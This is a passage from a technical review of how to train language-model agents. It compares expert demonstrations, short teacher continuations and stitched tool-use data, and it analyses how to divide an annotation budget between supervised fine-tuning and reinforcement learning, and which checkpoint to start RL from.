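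The team hypothesizes that copying the expert's solutions teaches the student patterns specific to those tasks, and that RL on the same tasks then amplifies these patterns, raising training reward without helping on new tasks. This is plausible with only 104 training tasks, but CAFT used the same tasks, so the overlap alone can't be the cause. A direct test would take demonstrations from half of the tasks and run RL on the other half. If the expert's episodes then helped on held-out tasks, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

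CAFT was already ahead before RL, a simpler factor that also contributed. On the held-out tasks, the CAFT model had scored 60.3%, the model trained on expert episodes 53.3%, and the untrained model 47.8%. After RL, CAFT's lead over the untrained start appears to have shrunk from about 12 points to 5, while the 5-point lead from expert episodes disappeared. The saving in RL steps is a clearer benefit than the final score, and both results come from a single small model on one benchmark.

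### Letting the teacher take over for a few turns

A teacher can also correct a student by taking over partway through the student's attempt. Ye and colleagues first train a student on full demonstrations and have it attempt the training tasks. They hand control to the teacher at a random turn in each attempt, let it play for a few turns, and keep what it does, whether or not it leads to success. They then retrain the original model on both the full demonstrations and these short continuations. In the keycard game, if the student had wandered north, the teacher might demonstrate walking back south and taking the keycard.

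Their comparison treats this as a budget question and counts teacher output in two ways. The first includes everything the teacher writes, which matters to a team that pays for each call to a large model. The second includes only the text that passes filtering and is used for SFT, which matters more to a team short of processors.

They compared the short continuations with three alternatives:

- more full demonstrations;
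- teacher continuations that run to the end of the task, keeping only the successful ones;
- the same successful continuations, but only from tasks that the student had failed.

On HotpotQA, a 3-billion-parameter student answered questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most five turns per question. Extra full demonstrations of the same 1,000 training questions brought diminishing returns. Having the teacher continue the student's own attempts gave higher accuracy for a similar amount of teacher output, and continuations of three teacher turns worked better than five. On ALFWorld's household tasks, continuations of five teacher turns beat having the teacher play to the end with 64, 128 and 256 training tasks. A long continuation soon becomes an ordinary teacher episode, and the extra teacher output could have been used for a correction elsewhere.

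Filtering demonstrations for success looked efficient when Ye and colleagues counted only the text used in SFT, but less efficient when they also counted the discarded text. With 64 ALFWorld tasks, the strictest filter left nothing to train on.

The largest tasks were command-line problems from Terminal-Bench-Dev, where the student was Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,520 full demonstrations | 11.4% |
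| 329 full demonstrations and 329 three-turn continuations | 16.0% |
| 720 full demonstrations and 720 three-turn continuations | 19.0% |
| 15,209 full demonstrations, then RL on 720 tasks | 17.3% |

The benchmark has only 70 questions, and Ye and colleagues ran each one three times. The difference between 19.0% and 17.3% could easily be chance, so it is fair to call the result about as good as ten times the demonstrations plus RL. The improvement over 11.4% is more convincing, since the two sets contain a similar number of examples and the continuations are much shorter than full demonstrations.

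Full demonstrations remain necessary. When Ye and colleagues varied the mixture on ALFWorld, combining full demonstrations with continuations worked better than using either alone. The best share of tasks to use for continuations was about 90%, 50% and 90% at three increasing budgets. These figures show no trend, so it's hard to recommend a particular ratio.

To choose where the teacher starts, Ye and colleagues pick one of the student's attempts and then a turn within it, so each attempt counts equally. Picking at random from all the turns pooled together would favor long attempts, many of which may be long only because the student was stuck. If half the attempts lasted two turns and half lasted 100, 98% of the starting points would come from the long ones. The teacher also needs the environment exactly as the student left it. Restoring it takes a saved snapshot or a replay of the student's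 actions, which is easy in a text game and slower in a software project.

The evidence for the RL stage is thinner. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports in a 2026 workshop abstract that the same models improved faster early in subsequent RL, but it gives no figures. Faster early progress would be consistent with the CAFT result, but it wouldn't establish that the final agent is better.

### Real tool use and stitched tool use

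ReTool, an earlier project on tool use in mathematics, used more heavily synthetic demonstrations, made by replacing some of the reasoning steps in long written solutions with tool calls and their results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* calls this "stitch-style" data and compares it with real episodes of a model using tools from start to finish. Two models were trained on each dataset and then attempted problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times each.

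| Model and test | Stitched: average | Real: average | Stitched: pass@32 | Real: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 6.8% | 17.9% | 42.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 5.2% | 18.2% | 25.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 4.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 3.7% | 29.8% | 22.2% | 72.9% |

The paper attributes the gap to the model's behavior in real episodes, where it works out which part of the problem suits a tool before calling it, checks intermediate results, and changes its approach after a failed attempt. A stitched episode contains the tool call but often omits the reason for it, so a student model can learn the format without learning when to call a tool.

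The two datasets come from different projects, so other differences between them could have contributed to the gap. The comparison also omits the untrained models, so it can't show whether either dataset improved them. All the scores were measured after SFT and before RL. The real episodes are very likely the better start for RL, because a pass@32 of 72.9% gives it far more successes to reinforce than 22.2% does, but this is an inference from the SFT scores. The tasks were also maths problems with a tool attached, where a tool call doesn't change the world the way cancelling a flight does.

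### Adding behaviour that helps RL

Demonstrations don't have to show the shortest correct solution. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, asked what a model should learn in SFT so that RL improves it more. They start from an approximation of how much one small GRPO update on a question changes expected reward across all the questions:

$$\Delta J \;\propto\; \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{q',o'}\Big[A(q',o')\,\big(\bar K_{+}-\bar K_{-}\big)\Big]$$

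Here α is the share of correct attempts in the group, and A(q′, o′) is the advantage of a response o′ to a question q′. K̄₊ measures how much raising the probability of the group's correct attempts would also raise the probability of o′, and K̄₋ measures the same effect for the group's incorrect attempts.

The square root is 0.5 when half the attempts are correct, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. Success rates closer to 50% therefore produce larger updates, as well as more groups with mixed results. The second part is large when reinforcing a correct solution to one problem also makes correct solutions to other problems more likely. This part depends on how the model reasons, which SFT can change. The derivation assumes a very small learning rate, data from the current model and a weak KL penalty.

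The BRIDGE method adds two kinds of behaviour to existing worked solutions. For exploration, it inserts deliberate false starts, which are attempts to work out a quantity before there is enough information, followed by recognition of the problem and backtracking. For exploitation, it gathers the relevant facts before a step and computes intermediate results explicitly. The false starts and the fact-gathering each appear with a probability of 10%, and the intermediate results appear at every step.

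Cen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems. On the arithmetic problems, BRIDGE and the baseline of unmodified solutions each used 2,000 SFT examples. Two other methods, which reordered either the facts in the question or the steps in the answer, used 8,000. The same RL training (GRPO) then improved the BRIDGE models more than the others.

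BRIDGE inserts behaviour by template, so its demonstrations are stitched too, but its insertions follow the logic of the problem. The solution abandons a step only when that step is impossible at that point, whereas a stitched tool call may replace reasoning that did not need a tool.

All of this evidence comes from problems with a single written answer, where a false start wastes a few words, and none of it comes from agents. On WebShop, a false start uses up one of the agent's 30 actions, and a mistaken purchase ends the episode. Demonstrations of exploration should therefore use actions that the agent can undo.

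### Demonstrations from the wrong domain

When good demonstrations are scarce in one environment, demonstrations from a similar one can be a poor substitute. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained one model on 3,553 ALFWorld demonstrations and then ran PPO in TextWorld, and trained another on 3,000 TextWorld demonstrations and then ran PPO in ALFWorld. They report "rapid policy collapse" in both cases and think habits learned from the demonstrations probably conflicted with what actions do in the new environment.

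ALFWorld and TextWorld look alike, and the prompts for both begin by telling the model that it is an expert TextWorld player. But an ALFWorld agent types "go to microwave 1", while a TextWorld agent types "go north". The resemblance may have made things worse, because the model had few signs that the old commands no longer applied.

The paper gives no success rates or training curves for these runs, so it's unclear how quickly the agents collapsed or whether they ever succeeded. The amount of imitation may also have contributed to the collapse. In the same paper, TextWorld agents that started with 60 TextWorld demonstrations improved under PPO, but the borrowed sets were at least 50 times larger. Without a run that starts from 3,000 TextWorld demonstrations and stays in TextWorld, we can't separate the effect of the wrong domain from that of too much SFT.

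Demonstrations don't need to come from the tasks the agent will face. The student models that Ye and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench-Dev had learned from other collections of shell commands and software bugs. However, the training and test tasks all used a command line, and a shared interface is probably the minimum requirement.

### A checklist before training

- Domain match: replay a sample of the demonstrations in the RL environment, using its own command format. If the environment rejects the commands or gives no reward at the end, fix or replace them. After a small SFT run, measure the success rate again, and don't start RL from a model that has become worse than the untrained one.
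- Coverage of the agent's own errors: read 20 of the agent's failed attempts, note the turn at which each one went wrong, and look for a demonstration that starts from a similar position. If there are hardly any, buy short teacher continuations, or critiques if reference answers already exist. Keep some full demonstrations in the set, and check that they show how to finish a task as well as how to explore.
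- Variety: once each task has a good solution, spend on new tasks before paying for more solutions to the old ones. Leave some RL tasks without demonstrations, so that memorised solutions show up as a gap in success between the two groups. The examples can also vary in length, which affects how long the model should imitate them.
- Correctness: score every full episode with the test that RL will use, and drop the failures. A three-turn continuation stops too early to score, so check a sample by hand and rely on a teacher that is good at the task. Deliberately corrupted demonstrations can show how sensitive the agent is to the errors that remain.

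## Dividing an annotation budget between demonstrations and RL

After choosing which demonstrations to use, a trainer has to decide how to split the budget between them and RL. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this on a multi-turn agent and recommended a mixture, but their results support spending everything on demonstrations at least as strongly.

### A thousand units on TextWorld

Each demonstration used ten units of the budget and each RL episode used one, so the 1,000 units could cover 100 demonstrations, 1,000 episodes, or a mix of the two. An "episode" here is a distinct game that PPO could replay.

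All training used small games, with two rooms, three objects and a four-command solution. The tests used new small games and large ones, with four rooms, six objects and an eight-command solution.

| Demonstrations | RL episodes | Small games, after SFT | Large games, after SFT | Small games, after PPO | Large games, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 17% (untrained) | 1% (untrained) | 88% | 12% |
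| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 59% | 15% | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 75% | 51% | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 71% | 53% | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 94% | 29% | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% | – | – |

The top row comes from a separate, longer run that cost five times the budget.

RL alone was the worst way to spend 1,000 units. Agents trained this way solved 54% of the small games, compared with 95% for demonstrations alone. Five times as many episodes raised the 54% to 88%, but success on the large games rose only from 11% to 12%.

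Wang and Ammanabrolu prefer the mixture of 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes. They say the agent trained on 100 demonstrations generalises poorly, because it solved only 55% of the large games. The agent trained on the mixture solved 59% of the large games but scored ten points lower on the small ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the large games matter. If they carry a weight of w, the mixture has the better overall score when

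$$0.85(1-w) + 0.59w \;>\; 0.95(1-w) + 0.55w$$

This requires w to exceed 0.10/0.14, or about 71%. With equal weights, the mixture scores 72% and demonstrations alone score 75%. A trainer who cares mainly about large games could also train on them directly. PPO on 5,000 large games, without demonstrations, reached the same 59%.

The mixture and the 100 demonstrations cost the same only because Wang and Ammanabrolu assume that a demonstration costs ten times as much as an episode. If that ratio is ρ, the mixture costs 60ρ + 400 units and the demonstrations cost 100ρ, so the mixture is cheaper only when ρ exceeds ten. The mixture would cost 520 units against 200 for the demonstrations at a ratio of two, and 1,600 against 2,000 at a ratio of 20.

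In the same table, RL changed the SFT models' performance on small games by +3, −3, +14 and +1 points after 20, 40, 60 and 80 demonstrations. On large games, the changes were 0, −7, +6 and +6. So most of the agents' ability came from the demonstrations. The only big gain from RL came after the 60-demonstration SFT run, which had done slightly worse than the 40-demonstration run, so some of that gain may have been recovery from an unlucky SFT run. Nobody ran RL after 100 demonstrations, which would have been the most useful test of whether RL adds anything to a strong prior.

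### Chance and the four-point gap

Success on the large games doesn't rise steadily with the number of demonstrations. After SFT alone, it goes from 15% to 51%, 53%, 29% and then 55% as demonstrations are added. Adding 20 demonstrations probably didn't cause the 24-point drop, and adding another 20 probably didn't cause the recovery.

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested their TextWorld agents on 100 held-out games and don't report repeating these training runs with different random seeds. The drop from 53% to 29% is about 3.6 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to the choice of test games. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Each SFT run made one pass over a few dozen demonstrations, so the results could depend heavily on which demonstrations were used and in what order.

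The mixture's four-point lead on large games is much smaller than swings of that size. If we treat the two test results as independent, the lead has a standard error of 7 points and a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +18.

The agents probably played the same 100 games, but even a game-by-game comparison, which is more sensitive, couldn't settle which agent is better. In the most favourable case, the mixture won every game that the other agent won, plus four more. If the agents were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that one of them won all four games on which they differed.

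The ten-point advantage for demonstrations alone on small games is better supported, with a 95% interval of 2 to 18 points. But that interval only accounts for the choice of test games, and a second training run could still change the result.

The experiment would need about 2,400 test games per agent and several training runs for each split to detect a true four-point gap 80% of the time. TextWorld can generate the games for almost nothing, so the extra training runs would be the main expense. The current experiment gives good evidence for buying demonstrations with this budget, but almost none for choosing 60 over 100.

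### Larger budgets on single-answer tasks

The TextWorld budget could cover at most 100 demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied budgets of up to 20,000 examples, though on tasks with a single written answer: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. They did over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples going to SFT.

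The remaining examples were preference pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The models learned from these mainly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and g measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As in RL, a higher β keeps the model closer to π_ref, the model that training started from. Because DPO is off-policy, these experiments compare demonstrations with existing judged answers rather than with trial and error.

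With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew beyond that, it worked better to spend an increasing share on preference pairs. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT performed as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

The TextWorld results fit the low end of this pattern, since the budget was small and demonstrations alone did as well as anything else. The comparison is loose because buying preference pairs is very different from buying replayable games.

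Skipping SFT gave worse results, especially in maths. With 10,000 examples, moving as little as a tenth of the budget to SFT improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 15–20%. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the models' answers. Before any fine-tuning, the model often replied with just a number or phrase, even when told to reason step by step. DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the required format, while a little SFT beforehand did. They attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving far from the reference model, which rarely wrote out its steps. Weakening the penalty by lowering β helped slightly, which is consistent with their explanation.

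These were base models, with only pretraining. Wang and Ammanabrolu started from models that already followed instructions, so their models already had some of the benefit of a small SFT stage. For an instruction-tuned model, a tenth of the budget may not be enough, or may not be necessary.

### What a demonstration costs

TextWorld's ratio of ten was an assumption, and the measured prices of a single written answer and a single judgement are often much closer than that. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for a maths solution written by GPT-4o and $0.0011 for a preference judgement, a ratio of about two. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a judgement.

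The ratio changes far more when the two kinds of data come from different sources. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30. Their synthetic pairs cost about $0.010 for helpfulness and $0.019 for summarisation. Combining these prices gives a wide range of ratios:

| Who writes and who judges | Demonstration | Preference pair | Cost ratio |
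|---|---|---|---|
| A model does both | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | about 2 |
| People do both | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 | 0.7–1.5 |
| People write, a model judges | $0.50–1.00 | $0.010 | 50–100 |
| A model writes, people judge | $0.0023 | $0.67–1.30 | 0.002–0.003 |

The prices come from different tasks and years, so the ratios are rough, but who does the work clearly affects the price more than whether the product is a demonstration or a judgement. When models do all the work, judging can cost more than writing. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write the helpfulness conversations for $16 and a larger one vote 32 times on each pair of answers for $1,053.

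They then compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, using SFT followed by DPO on the same examples. For helpfulness, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data brought most of the improvement. The best human dataset became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook synthetic data for two of three models. For summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Another language model judged the results, and it may favour text written by models. However, it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

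Spending a small annotation budget can also make a model worse. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B produced summaries that the judge preferred to the reference 41% of the time. After training on 230 human examples, that rate fell to 20%, and recovering the original rate took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800. Both training stages used the same data, so we can't tell which one caused the drop. Any comparison of splits should include the untrained model, since every split of a small budget might do worse than no training.

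Raghavendra and colleagues simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 for maths and instruction following. At most ratios, the best plan was to start with some SFT and then spend mostly on preference data. Giving SFT a large share of the budget was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than judgements.

#### Pricing agent data

For an agent, both prices take more care to calculate. The price of a demonstration should include the teacher's discarded attempts, which earlier comparisons often left out, according to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*. The expert on WebShop succeeded 53% of the time, so keeping only its successes would nearly double the price of each demonstration kept.

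The cost of RL depends on whether the trainer counts games or attempts. Wang and Ammanabrolu counted each game once, but the 400 games in their mixture could have produced up to 40,000 attempts over 100 passes. If the trainer pays for all 40,000 attempts, the mixture is cheaper than 100 demonstrations only when a demonstration costs more than 1,000 attempts.

Comparing SFT and RL on equal numbers of attempts rather than equal numbers of problems can change the conclusion, as an experiment in maths shows. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems with SFT and with GRPO. When SFT got one correct solution per problem, RL did better on reasoning tests outside maths, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT got as many solutions as RL had made attempts, about 138,000 including wrong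 ones, it did as well as RL on those tests. The solutions came from a larger model or from a model already trained with RL, so SFT still needed a capable source.

The price should also include processor time. This costs a fraction of a cent per example for single answers, but DeepSWE's run on software tasks took about two H100-hours for each of its 4,500 tasks.

### Near-optimal regions

With so much uncertainty about prices and test scores, looking for the single best split is rather hopeful. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, look instead for every split that comes close to the best. For a model of size N and a budget B, let r be the share of the budget spent on SFT and P the model's score after both stages. The near-optimal region is

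$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B) = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1] \;:\; P(N,r,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(N,r',B) \,\Big\}$$

The tolerance ε is the fraction of the best score that the trainer is willing to lose. If the best split scores 80% and ε is 10%, every split that scores at least 72% is near-optimal.

Wang and colleagues used the same four tasks and five shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) as Raghavendra and colleagues. They define the region's width as the distance between its lowest and highest share. At a 10% tolerance, the region covered 55–75% of possible splits on most tasks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. These figures are averages over several budgets, because a five-point grid can only give widths of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A nine-point grid gave similar results on maths and summarisation.

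Most of the experiments used DPO, but the pattern also held for Llama models trained with GRPO, with somewhat more fluctuation. All the main results come from budgets of at least 5,000 examples. Below that, scores were noisy and the ranking of the splits kept changing, as also appears to happen in the TextWorld table.

#### How prices change the region

Wang and colleagues repeated the maths and summarisation experiments with demonstrations costing one, two, five or ten times as much as preference pairs. The region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. They left out the split with no SFT because it consistently did worse than the others.

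When a demonstration instead cost half as much as a preference pair, the region for maths shrank to one split on the smallest Llama model, even at a 10% tolerance. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it covered only a quarter of the range. A trainer therefore has more reason to search carefully when demonstrations are cheap than when they are expensive.

The split still matters at TextWorld's ratio of ten, where success on the small games ranged from 54% to 95% across splits.

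#### How much a wide region is worth

A 10% tolerance is generous. An agent whose success rate drops from 95% to 86% still counts as near-optimal, but it fails almost three times as often. When software acts without supervision, customers may mainly notice the failure rate.

Even within a wide region of good splits, the choice of split can waste a lot of money. Scores tend to flatten as the budget grows, so gaining a few points can take thousands more examples. A wide region is therefore compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that 5,000 well-divided examples matched 20,000 badly divided ones. The split matters more to a trainer who is still deciding how much data to buy than to one who has already bought it.

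Sometimes the region of near-optimal splits is wide because training achieves little under any split. On helpfulness, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the region usually widens as models get larger. This partly follows from the definition, since a 10% tolerance allows a loss of three points for a small model whose best score is 30%, but eight for a large model whose best score is 80%. When they instead gave every model size the same margin in points, based on the smallest model's best score, the widening mostly survived for Qwen2.5. For Llama it weakened, and in maths it disappeared, with only one split near-optimal at 8 billion parameters. So there is little evidence that large models are inherently less sensitive to the split.

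#### Missing tests

None of these experiments involved a multi-turn agent. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test PPO, the algorithm that worked best on TextWorld. Most runs used one random seed, although the main patterns held in a three-seed check on maths and summarisation.

The models were also tested only on questions similar to their training data, which is a serious gap because the best split for familiar tasks may be a poor one for unfamiliar tasks. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of task in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. For one task, predicting how a genetic variant leads to a disease, they divided eight passes over the training data between SFT and GRPO, then tested the models on biological pathways that were in the training data and on ones that weren't.

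On familiar pathways, accuracy peaked at about 94–95% after a few passes of SFT. On unfamiliar ones, it peaked at about 78% when SFT took a small share of the eight passes. When all eight passes were SFT, accuracy fell to 71% for one model and 68% for another. RL alone was also worse than a mixture. Fesser and colleagues point out that a pass of RL uses more compute than a pass of SFT, so the comparison is unfair to SFT. The experiment also split training passes rather than annotation money.

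This result is more favourable to RL than TextWorld's, where demonstrations alone came within four points of the best score on large games. But the new tasks were unfamiliar in different ways. A large TextWorld game needs more of the same commands as a small one, while an unfamiliar biological pathway may involve a mechanism that no training example describes. A trainer should therefore identify the kind of new task the agent will face, and test on that kind, before choosing a split.

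### The TextWorld splits as a near-optimal region

Wang and colleagues didn't study TextWorld, but their definition is easy to apply to its scores. The calculation below uses the six 1,000-unit splits and each agent's final score.

| Tolerance | Needed on small games | Demonstrations in near-optimal splits | Needed on large games | Demonstrations in near-optimal splits | Near-optimal on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
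| 10% | 85.5% | 80, 100 | 53.1% | 60, 100 | 100 only |
| 5% | 90.3% | 80, 100 | 56.1% | 60 | none |

At a 10% tolerance, 100 demonstrations with no RL is the only split that is near-optimal on both tests. No split passes both at 5%, and the smallest tolerance at which one does is about 7%, with the same split.

These results depend on one or two games. The mixture of 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes scored 85% on small games, and one more win would have made it near-optimal at 10%. Two more wins on the large games would have made 100 demonstrations near-optimal at 5%. With only 100 test games, a trainer can't reliably use the near-optimal region to separate these two options.

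On large games, the near-optimal region at 10% also has a gap. Spending 60% or 100% of the budget on demonstrations is near-optimal, but spending 80% gives a success rate of only 35%. Wang and colleagues found that near-optimal splits are generally adjacent, and they recommend choosing the midpoint of the region. Here the midpoint is 80%, the only split in that range that a trainer should avoid. The dip is probably due to a bad training run, but someone with one run per split can't tell.

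The region is also narrow. On small games it covers a fifth of the range, far less than the 55–75% typical of single-answer tasks. The tiny budget, the noise and the multi-turn setting could all contribute. Until someone repeats the experiment with more demonstrations and several seeds, it isn't safe to assume that a poor split does as little harm for agents as it does on single-answer tasks.

### Using a small model to choose the split

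Wang and colleagues turn their analysis into a procedure. The trainer takes the smallest model in the family, trains it with each of the five splits at the full budget, and finds the region at a tolerance of 5–10%. The trainer then uses the split at the region's midpoint for the larger model.

They tested this on their existing runs of Llama and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The chosen split was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and in 97.1% at a 10% tolerance.

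At a 10% tolerance, much of this success is easy to get because the near-optimal region is wide. In a comparison on three combinations of task and model family, spending half the budget on SFT was near-optimal 70%, 70% and 100% of the time, while splits taken from the small model were near-optimal 95–100% of the time. The small model was much more useful at a 5% tolerance, where its splits were near-optimal 90–95% of the time, compared with 20–60% for the even split.

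The sweep takes little processor time. With 10,000 examples per run, five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPU-minutes and cost about $2.10, the same as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model. Sweeping the larger model would have cost five times as much.

Sweeping the full range of splits takes twice the annotation budget, because testing 100% SFT requires the whole budget in demonstrations and testing 0% requires the whole budget again in RL data. Wang and colleagues already had both kinds of data because they used public datasets. A team that had to pay for its data would be better off, after the sweep, training on everything it had bought. On TextWorld at the ten-to-one price, the sweep needs 100 demonstrations and 1,000 episodes, which cost 2,000 units.

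A smaller pilot avoids most of this cost. If the trainer runs the sweep at a fifth of the full budget, the data take up two fifths of that budget, one for demonstrations and one for episodes, and can all be reused in the final training set. The trainer can then divide the remaining three fifths based on the pilot's results, so the final share of demonstrations can be anything from 20% to 80%. With 1,000 TextWorld units, the pilot would use 20 demonstrations and 200 episodes.

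Raghavendra and colleagues found that small budgets favour SFT, so the best share of demonstrations in a pilot is probably higher than for the full budget. Results from small budgets are also noisier, so the pilot runs need repeating.

The best split for a small agent may also differ from the best split for a large one. The 7-billion-parameter model won most small TextWorld games before any training on them, so it may not need the demonstrations that help the 1.5-billion-parameter model get started. No one has tested whether splits transfer between agents of different sizes, so trainers need to check their final choice on the model they intend to deploy.

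For an agent, the whole procedure would look like this:

1. Set the prices. Include the teacher's failed episodes in the price of a demonstration. Decide whether RL is charged per task or per attempt, and add processor time if an episode is long.
2. Fix the tests before training. Use one set of familiar tasks and one set of the unfamiliar tasks that the agent will actually meet, and write down how much each set counts. With success rates near 60%, it takes about 400 test tasks per agent to detect a ten-point difference reliably and about 1,500 to detect a five-point one.
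3. Buy the pilot data, with a fifth of the budget in demonstrations and a fifth in RL tasks. If a program generates the tasks for free, only the demonstrations cost anything.
4. Train the smallest model that sometimes succeeds, using SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Use the same environment, prompts and RL algorithm as in the final run, with three random seeds per split. Score the untrained model too.
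5. Find the near-optimal region separately for each test set, starting with a 5% tolerance. If no split is near-optimal on both, use the weights from step 2 to choose, or accept a larger tolerance knowingly. Take the midpoint only if the splits around it also score well. If there's a hole in the region, repeat those runs first.
6. Spend part of the remaining money at the chosen split and train the target model. Also train it with fewer demonstrations, since both the small budget and the small model probably exaggerated the need for them. Let the better of the two decide how to spend the rest.

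## Deciding how long to imitate and which checkpoint to hand over

A trainer with a set of demonstrations has to decide how many times the model should go through them. Training software saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and RL can start from any of them. The checkpoint that solves the most tasks after SFT is often a mediocre starting point, even though it is the natural choice. In one experiment on code, it was the worst of five.

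### Why the highest SFT score can mislead

Suppose an early checkpoint has a 30% chance of solving each task, while a later one always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The later checkpoint has the higher success rate, but none of its GRPO groups would contain both successes and failures, compared with 94% of the early checkpoint's groups at a group size of eight.

Real checkpoints are less extreme, but long SFT pushes a model in this direction. The loss keeps falling as the model puts more probability on a demonstrated token, even when it already picks that token nearly every time. Success on a single attempt can keep rising while other good solutions become rarer.

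In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) measured how far scores after SFT diverge from scores after RL. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and GRPO, using over a million GPU-hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

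Repeating the same demonstrations affected two other models differently. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs (passes over the data) of SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored much higher after SFT than before it, but its score after RL got worse with more SFT. When the Qwen3 model got new examples instead of repeated ones, its final score didn't change. Perhaps it had already learned most of what the demonstrations could teach.

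In most of these experiments, though, training on half the examples twice worked better than training on all of them once, both before and after RL, so a single epoch isn't automatically the safe choice. If the same holds for agents, then when demonstrations are expensive, a trainer could buy fewer and train on them twice.

The SFT score can also mislead when choosing examples. Kang and colleagues trained models on the shortest solutions in a dataset, on the longest, and on a random sample. The short solutions raised the SFT score fastest, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but they led to a clearly lower score after RL than the random sample did. *ASTER* (2026) reports a similar result for models that call tools while solving maths problems. Demonstrations with few tool calls taught the model to use the tool mainly for checking answers, and it mostly kept that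 habit through RL. Demonstrations with at least nine calls gave better results after RL.

### Predicting the result of RL

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that predict the final score before anyone pays for RL, and found two.

One measure is the loss on demonstrations that the model hasn't trained on. During long SFT this loss eventually rises, even while the model's success rate is still improving. The more it rose, the less the model gained from RL. Measuring it takes very little compute, since the model doesn't have to generate anything. But it is only useful for comparing models trained on the same kind of demonstrations, because a model usually has a lower loss on data that resemble its training set.

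The other is pass@k with a large k. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 77%. Kang and colleagues used k = 64, estimated from 256 attempts per problem. RL tends to make a model reliable at problems it can already solve sometimes, and pass@64 counts roughly how many of those there are.

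The table shows how closely each measurement's ranking of the models matched their actual ranking after RL. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| What varied | Model | SFT score | Loss on unseen examples | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
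| Choice of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

With a correlation of 0.7 or more, the SFT score still usually separates good checkpoints from bad ones, and its mistakes are mostly among the better ones. The final score was harder to predict than the ranking. For Mistral trained for different lengths of time, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation in final score and the loss explained 79%, both with wide margins of error.

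Pass@k did not always rank models correctly in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 19 models trained on logic puzzles with different versions of the SFT loss. It will also fail if the tasks are so easy that every checkpoint solves about 90% of them at least once in 64 attempts, because that leaves little room for the checkpoints to differ.

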